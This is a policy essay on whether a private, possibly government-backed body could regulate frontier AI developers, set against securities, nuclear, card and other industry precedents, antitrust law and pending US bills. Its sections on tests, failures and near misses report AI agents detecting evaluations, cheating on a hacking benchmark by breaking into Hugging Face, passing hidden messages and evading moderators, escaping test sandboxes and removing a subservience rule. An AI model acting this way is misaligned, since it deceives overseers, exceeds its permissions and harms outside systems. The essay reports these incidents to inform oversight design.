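The New York Stock Exchange's rules had government backing, but two Supreme Court cases show that this backing protected the exchange from antitrust suits only where a government agency also oversaw what it did. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut their private phone lines to a Texas dealer, Harold Silver, without telling him why. In 1963 the Court let him sue under antitrust law because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a suit against the exchange's fixed commissions, which were plain price-fixing, because the SEC had power over those rates and had used it.

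Government backing for a private body doesn't protect its members from antitrust claims over separate deals they make with each other. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar belonged to a government-supervised body, but they still paid about $1 billion to settle customers' antitrust claims.

SAFA would have no such protection if it launched as a purely private body, and a lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act as a stopgap. It allows the president to sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and shield it from antitrust claims. Only Congress could make membership compulsory.

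### A FINRA for AI

Thomas's main argument is about competition. If one developer tests for longer than its rivals, it releases later and loses customers to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two extra months of testing cost a developer $300 million if its rivals release without waiting, but $50 million if they wait too. If each developer values the extra safety at $100 million, none will wait alone, but all would accept a rule that made everyone wait. A voluntary body can write that rule, but any member can leave when the $300 million is at stake.

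He first proposed turning the Frontier Model Forum into a legally backed regulator. In July 2026 he published a more detailed design, with these main features:

- Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, a measure of the computing used, would be bound by the rules. The supervising agency would update this threshold, since the members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.
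- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- The agency could ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only the developer's own staff would use them.
- The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold it.

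Thomas's strongest argument for a private body is that it could hire people the government can't. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay.

The plan for the board is less convincing. A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry keep out anyone it expected to be a tough critic. He had already replaced his April idea of a board seat for every company with elections, partly because a company with its own seat could more easily push for rules that helped it alone.

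He also expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That could happen, but the body would have perhaps a dozen members, and a company may hesitate to demand a harsh penalty for a rival whose goodwill it may need a few months later.

Google published a version of this proposal in June 2026. In July, Thomas writes, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators, but it lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance arrangements needed to judge tests for biological or cyber weapons. Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI testing center. By September the White House had told the companies to agree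 on standards among themselves first, which seems to have shelved the idea.

The government can already stop a model without a legally backed private body. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A legally backed body would add a way to appeal and rules that developers could read in advance.

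The arrangement might also add some distance from politics. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas looks to the private body's board for independence, because the president couldn't dismiss its members. This reverses the usual argument that a public agency is needed to restrain the private body.

### One body, several, or none with legal force

The Cato Institute argues that a single AI version of FINRA would do too much, since it might write standards, license auditors, inspect developers, judge disputes, suspend releases and issue fines. Cato expects that such a powerful body would attract demands for closer federal control until it effectively became a government agency. It proposes several private evaluation bodies instead, each answering to an existing agency, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biological risks. Any decision to block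 a model or punish a developer would be made by the government or take effect only after prompt independent review.

There is a strong case for leaving coercion to the government, and after Alpine that may be the only legally safe option. Having several private bodies is harder to justify. Cato wants evaluators to compete but admits that developers might choose the easiest one. A single model may also be good at both hacking and biology, so its developer could face several inspections that require the same scarce experts.

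Dean Ball proposed a looser arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private overseers, and a developer that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach.

If developers choose their overseer, overseers have a reason to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. The scheme tries to deter developers from choosing lax overseers by removing the legal protection from every developer under an overseer whose licence the government revokes. Whether this works depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protection is worth $100 million a year and a lax overseer saves a developer $20 million. With a 10% chance of losing the protection, the expected loss is $10 million, so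 the developer picks the lax overseer. At 30%, it picks a strict one. To make revocation likely enough, the government would have to spot lax overseers before a disaster, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to leave to private overseers.

Thomas adds that the scheme allows for small, specialised overseers, whose few members would put little pressure on one another. Protection from lawsuits, the scheme's reward, is also worth least to a developer for the largest catastrophes, which are the main reason for having overseers. A developer facing damages far larger than its assets would go bankrupt either way.

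Mueller and Yoo (2026) favour voluntary consensus standards, which engineers from many organisations negotiate. Nobody has to adopt them, so they avoid the constitutional problem. Such standards have worked well where everyone gains from doing things the same way, as with plugs and internet protocols, and a 1995 law already requires federal agencies to use them where practical. They could help AI developers agree on how to run and report a test. But the power industry's reliability rules were also voluntary before the 2003 blackout, and until then FirstEnergy lost little by ignoring them.

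### What state law already requires

State laws now give some force to the promises developers write for themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it is the first state law to require such audits.

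CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks of this kind. They are easy to agree on because they leave most of the content to the developer. Auditors in Illinois will check each company against its own promises, so the law could discourage companies from making ambitious ones.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

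| Bill | Who would check the models | Other powers | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Private verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Original Republican sponsor not formally on the new version |
| MONITOR | Private verification organisations | Developers need approval before any release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
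| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft, the only one with backing from both parties |

FRONTIER comes closest to leaving the work to private bodies, and its original July text gives the most detail on how that might work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, explains that the bill sorts developers of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers by size. Large developers must publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

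Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these verifiers can lose their licences if the models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives a verifier a reason to report problems in writing. But the developer still chooses and pays the verifier, and the threat of losing a licence did little to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

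Verifiers would apply an odder standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. Many people would want a limit on the risk itself, however useful the model is.

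Another flaw is that the July text lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to get more from each operation, dangerous abilities will appear in models trained with less compute, and the regulator would have no power to adjust the threshold to cover them.

Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day, so it might treat a single fine as a business expense. Ignoring an emergency order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. These orders would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. They would also be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That restriction looks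 like a response to the improvised use of export controls.

Cato recommends a similar division of labour, in which private organisations carry out the checks and a public official can stop a developer. MONITOR also relies on private verifiers, but a developer would have to wait for permission before releasing a model, whereas under FRONTIER it may release one unless the government objects.

SAFE AI would give private bodies the smallest role. One of its sponsors said when introducing its outline in November that "No industry gets to police itself", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Brokers do partly police themselves, but under SEC oversight. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports had urged the Senate to let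 the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, as SAFE AI would. SAFE AI would also let the Commerce Department's testing center require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim thinks would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The government would still have to hire evaluators skilled enough to work inside these companies while paying them government salaries.

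The bills have also moved away from overriding state law. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. FRONTIER's July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier safety reports, audits and incidents. By December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. This matters partly because the Illinois audits would probably begin before most of SAFE AI's measures, even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Those measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

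## Do the conditions for effective self-governance hold for frontier AI developers?

Congress had passed none of those bills by early December 2026, so SAFA would have to start with the pressures that already exist. Private bodies in other industries have worked best when:

- a gatekeeper could refuse access to firms that broke the rules
- a stable test could measure compliance
- outsiders could see failures and trace them to a firm
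- firms shared a reputation, and few stood outside the body
- someone who bore the losses could put a price on them
- a public authority was ready to step in
- the law allowed the body's members to penalise one another

AI developers partly meet several of these conditions. The largest gaps are in testing, insurance and the number of capable developers that would not join a standard-setting body.

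### Can anyone shut a developer out?

Card networks can stop a shop from taking cards, and Chrome can make a certificate worthless. The nearest private equivalents for AI are the companies that supply computing power, because a frontier developer needs huge numbers of chips to train a model and run it for customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records and enforce rules. It rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they run and finds that 15 could use commercially available technology, although they work reliably only if the company running the model cooperates.

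The suppliers are too close to the developers to make good gatekeepers. They make money when developers grow, unlike the fire insurers behind UL, who lost money when a product failed. Google rents out computing power, designs chips and is a founder of SAFA. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, and its chief executive opposed a government-backed standards body.

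Still, a cloud company could require SAFA's certificate in its contracts, as banks do with the card standard. While computing power is scarce, it could rent a banned developer's chips to someone else, so enforcement might cost it less than dropping a merchant costs a bank. But as of early December, no supplier had publicly offered to require the certificate.

Large customers look less promising as a source of pressure on developers. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, points out that a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to get certified, as happens in several industries. AI models serve so many industries that no buyer has that much influence. The paper's 50 interviews with standards experts also suggest that few companies have adopted existing international AI standards.

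The US government, however, has already restricted who can use a developer's models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

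Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

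So a gatekeeper for AI can act as fast as a browser maker, at least against models that customers access over the internet. But this gatekeeper is the government, and nothing connects its decisions to SAFA's findings.

### Is there a stable test?

A manufacturer that disagreed with a UL result could repeat the fire test on another sample. Frontier models are harder to test, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes output text saying it was being tested, and that it behaved somewhat worse in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with detecting a test.

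In 2026 Anthropic had the opposite problem when its models mistook the real world for a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. During one exercise, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems.

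If a model's behaviour depends on whether the setting seems real, a good test result is weaker evidence of what it will do for customers, a problem that furnace tests don't have.

Models can also cheat. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI software, to find answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had a correct answer from cheating but thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the cheats would have counted. (Breaking into Hugging Face was admittedly good evidence that they could hack.)

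A test that works on one model may also work less well on the next. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found this reasoning much less revealing for its new model, Astra, than for the previous one.

Traditional standard setters would struggle to keep up with frontier AI. International bodies review their standards every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), while developers replace models within months. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should handle well-understood problems and leave the newest ones to faster partners. SAFA could be one of those partners, but it would still need measurable criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*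 (2026) found that developers' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

The best reply is that many safety measures don't require measuring a model's abilities or motives. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the exercises live, could have prevented its incidents. An auditor can verify both practices, much as a payment card assessor verifies a quarterly scan. A checklist would have missed the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents get out, but a rule about when staff must stop a test might have helped.

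Developers have stable tests for much of ordinary security, but not yet for the most important question, whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Do failures come to light?

Certificate logs let anyone catch a careless certificate authority, while Federal Pacific hid the faults in its breakers by running its own tests. The AI incidents of 2026 were harder for outsiders to detect than a certificate authority's mistakes, but easier than Federal Pacific's faults.

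OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In May its agents, which were supposed to work separately, began leaving one another messages in a software store on the company's research network. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store without its leaders understanding what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

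OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but the company could not identify the model. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when its agents were also taking control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

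That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found the three incidents, which involved six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

An auditor who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic found them because it could search all of the records. These records are much better evidence than a burnt-out building, but the developer owns them and decides who can see them.

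In another case, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki for about two months to share tips on cheating, making more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers published the story in September without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

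Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman then found six sets of investigators who had traced the agents to more than 10 other sites. The investigators matched identical strings of text, similar usernames and oddly specific questions, such as ones about cancer in Iowa. On the German wiki, about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Agents that hid their activity better would have been much harder to identify, and some of the agents on the wiki had already tried to hide from its moderators.

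Nolan writes that no American law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. The European Union gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst. The European Commission said it had received a report. OpenAI also adopted a voluntary policy, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released six more reports with it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

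The developers deserve some credit. OpenAI published a detailed account of a very embarrassing failure, and Anthropic looked for failures that its victims had missed. Card companies have rarely been so open about a breach. But the wiki case shows that a company may prefer to say nothing. Outsiders can expect to discover failures that affect other people's computers and leave obvious traces, but they would probably miss one that stayed inside a developer's network, and they might never learn that a terrorist had used a particular model for advice.

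### Do developers share a reputation?

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and all of them would suffer from another accident like Three Mile Island. Politicians seem to judge AI developers as a group too, since six companies signed the White House accord after an accident at one of them.

Frontier AI developers may have much less of a shared reputation among customers. There are only a few leading developers, and they are far better known than most chemical companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes comparisons of their safety practices. When Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, it listed the ways they differed from OpenAI's. The list may be fair, but a company has more reason to write one when it thinks the public can tell it apart from its rivals.

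The number of developers outside SAFA is a bigger problem. Meta and most open-source developers will probably stay out at first, and Chinese developers have given no sign of joining. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese companies only months behind American ones, partly because they train their models on the output of American models. Cloud companies also have no way to cut off people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

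Strict rules for members could help these outsiders by driving away careful customers as well as dangerous ones. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, for example, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

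SAFA doesn't have to cover every developer. If new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, a body that includes the leading developers would see them first and could warn governments and potential victims. That would be very useful even if other developers caught up six months later. But the benefit would mostly be extra time, and a member that waits while outsiders catch up loses more each month. This condition doesn't hold well enough for SAFA to rely on it.

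### Who would insure the losses?

Fire insurers funded UL's early work because they covered the losses from fires. AI developers have no comparable backer, and some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

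A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying something closer to UL's approach. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses use or sell. Auditors check an agent for problems such as leaked data and made-up answers, and certification can help a company buy insurance against them. The start-up revises the standard every quarter, far more often than the card council revises its own. It also has a reason to keep the standard strict, because lenient certification would lead to more claims.

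AIUC-1 is a promising way to deal with a customer service agent that offers refunds it shouldn't. But frontier developers' largest risks are much harder to insure because one flaw can affect every customer at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer will nearly always pay out between $80 million and $120 million. Now suppose all the businesses use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing at every business at once. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails, which few insurers could survive. Insurers also have no history of such failures from which to estimate that 1%, whereas UL's insurers had records of thousands of fires.

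Nuclear power suggests a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in the safety of all the others. AI developers could agree to a similar arrangement, which would give SAFA's members a much better reason to inspect one another closely.

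AI has no liability pool like the nuclear industry's. Even that arrangement caps operators' liability, so the public or the victims bear the cost of the worst accidents. For now, insurers can price some small losses from AI but almost no catastrophic ones.

### Is a public authority ready to act?

INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little visible effect until the federal regulator closed the plant. The June letter to Anthropic shows that the government can also act against an AI developer, and very quickly, but it lacks a settled basis for doing so.

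Mayer Brown calls the Commerce Department's reasoning novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also counted remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't one. Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

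The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Some people suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who doubted that the model had seriously alarmed anyone in government. That is speculation, but it would have been easier to dismiss if the government had published its reasons.

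A June executive order also set up what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre is left-leaning, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato thinks developers that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

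The government's threat is far stronger than anything that stood behind the chemical makers' code, and developers that don't know what might provoke the government arguably have reason to be careful about everything. But a threat supports a private standard only if following the standard makes punishment less likely, and developers have little idea how to avoid punishment. The Future of Life Institute considered Anthropic's safety framework comparatively detailed, and the government still forced Anthropic's models offline.

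### Is it legal for rivals to punish one another?

FINRA's members can discipline one another because federal law requires them to. AI developers have no such protection, and on 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Associated Press reports that they want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

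The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

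The subscribers object to rival companies deciding together to slow down. They accept that any one company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, they would have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements from four executives might not be enough.

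Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least make them possible. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal almost automatically. They usually judge product standards by weighing the benefits against the harm. A shared test for biological risks looks like a product standard, while an agreement that nobody will release a new model before March looks much more like a cut in output.

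Good intentions are unlikely to protect the second kind in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and AI developers would be making a rather similar argument about safety. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private group couldn't overrule that decision by arguing that competition was dangerous.

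Most experts seem to want clearer antitrust rules. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter developers from even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the antitrust agencies for "safe harbors", meaning kinds of cooperation that companies could be sure were legal. The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about standards and safety tests. But when the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

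Guidance would probably be enough for SAFA to write tests and publish the results. It would be less reassuring if SAFA set a common waiting period or asked cloud companies to cut off a member that ignored it. SAFA would need these powers most, so it has a strong reason to want Congress to approve them explicitly.

### Would a developer delay a release?

The inequality for when a firm obeys can bring several of these conditions together. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

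A developer has a new model ready. Waiting two months would cost it $400 million in lost sales, but it could use the time to fix a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the world as a whole would be better off if the developer waited.

The developer's expected loss is smaller because it can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $300 billion, the flaw costs it only $300 million on average. SAFA also requires the delay and has a 90% chance of noticing a violation, but its worst penalty is to expel the developer, whose membership is worth $50 million. The expected penalty therefore adds $45 million to the value of waiting, for a total of $345 million. This is less than $400 million, so the developer releases the model.

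Suppose the government could also block the model, at a cost to the developer of $1 billion. The effect depends on how predictable the government is:

| The developer's situation | Value of waiting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA acts alone | $345 million | Releases |
| 20% chance of a government block if it doesn't wait, none if it does | $545 million | Waits |
| 20% chance if it doesn't wait, 15% even if it does | $395 million | Releases |

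An unpredictable government can therefore threaten a developer with huge losses and still barely change the developer's decision. A joint delay might work better because the developer would lose fewer sales if its rivals also waited, but the September lawsuit challenges this kind of agreement.

Companies sometimes do more than this calculation predicts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No law or standards body required this, but OpenAI had just had a very public accident. In June, the staff on call let a test run even though stopping it would have cost far less.

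### Can an industry learn from disasters it can't afford?

Critics can reasonably argue that private regimes that learned mostly from past harm are a bad model for AI. A safety standard written after the first AI-assisted pandemic would come too late for millions of people, and if an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be nobody able to write one.

A clean record offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes. If each new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the industry would still have a 74% chance of releasing 300 models without a catastrophe, after which developers would probably feel quite safe.

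The usual reply is that an industry can study its near misses, as pilots do when they report mistakes to NASA. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and began building stricter barriers around its tests. Anthropic found and disclosed its own incidents within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests at the first signs of trouble. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nobody died in these incidents, and developers learned a lot from them.

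They also learned slowly at times. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. About two months later, in late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

Independent investigators also need time and access. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack. They got a few days in its offices, and their review covered roughly the week of the breach but not the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. Unlike air crash investigators, such groups depend on the company they investigate for future access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that they have to think about keeping the company's goodwill.

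Even perfect investigations of near misses would teach developers mainly about accidents that resemble those near misses. BP's falling injury rate, for example, was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. Escapes from a test environment probably help developers predict future escapes by similar models, but they may not help much with a more capable model that hides what it is doing, or with a person who quietly uses one to design a virus.

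SAFA should collect reports of near misses from the start, but it can't rely on them alone. Where the first real failure could be irreversible, a developer should have to make the case that a model is safe before training or releasing it. None of the private bodies in the other industries has had to judge that kind of case with so little experience, although nuclear regulators do something similar when they license a new reactor design.

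The table compares AI with the seven industries. The entries are rough judgements, and those for chemicals refer to the 1990s.

| Condition | Cards | Electrical | Forests | Chemicals | Nuclear | Web certificates | Securities | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the government |
| Stable test | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | For ordinary security, not for dangerous abilities |
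| Visible failures | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | When they reach outsiders' computers |
| Shared reputation, few outsiders | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some shared reputation, many outsiders |
| Losses priced by someone who bears them | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Small losses only |
| Public authority ready | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Strong powers, unclear rules |
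| Lawful penalties | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear for joint delays and boycotts |
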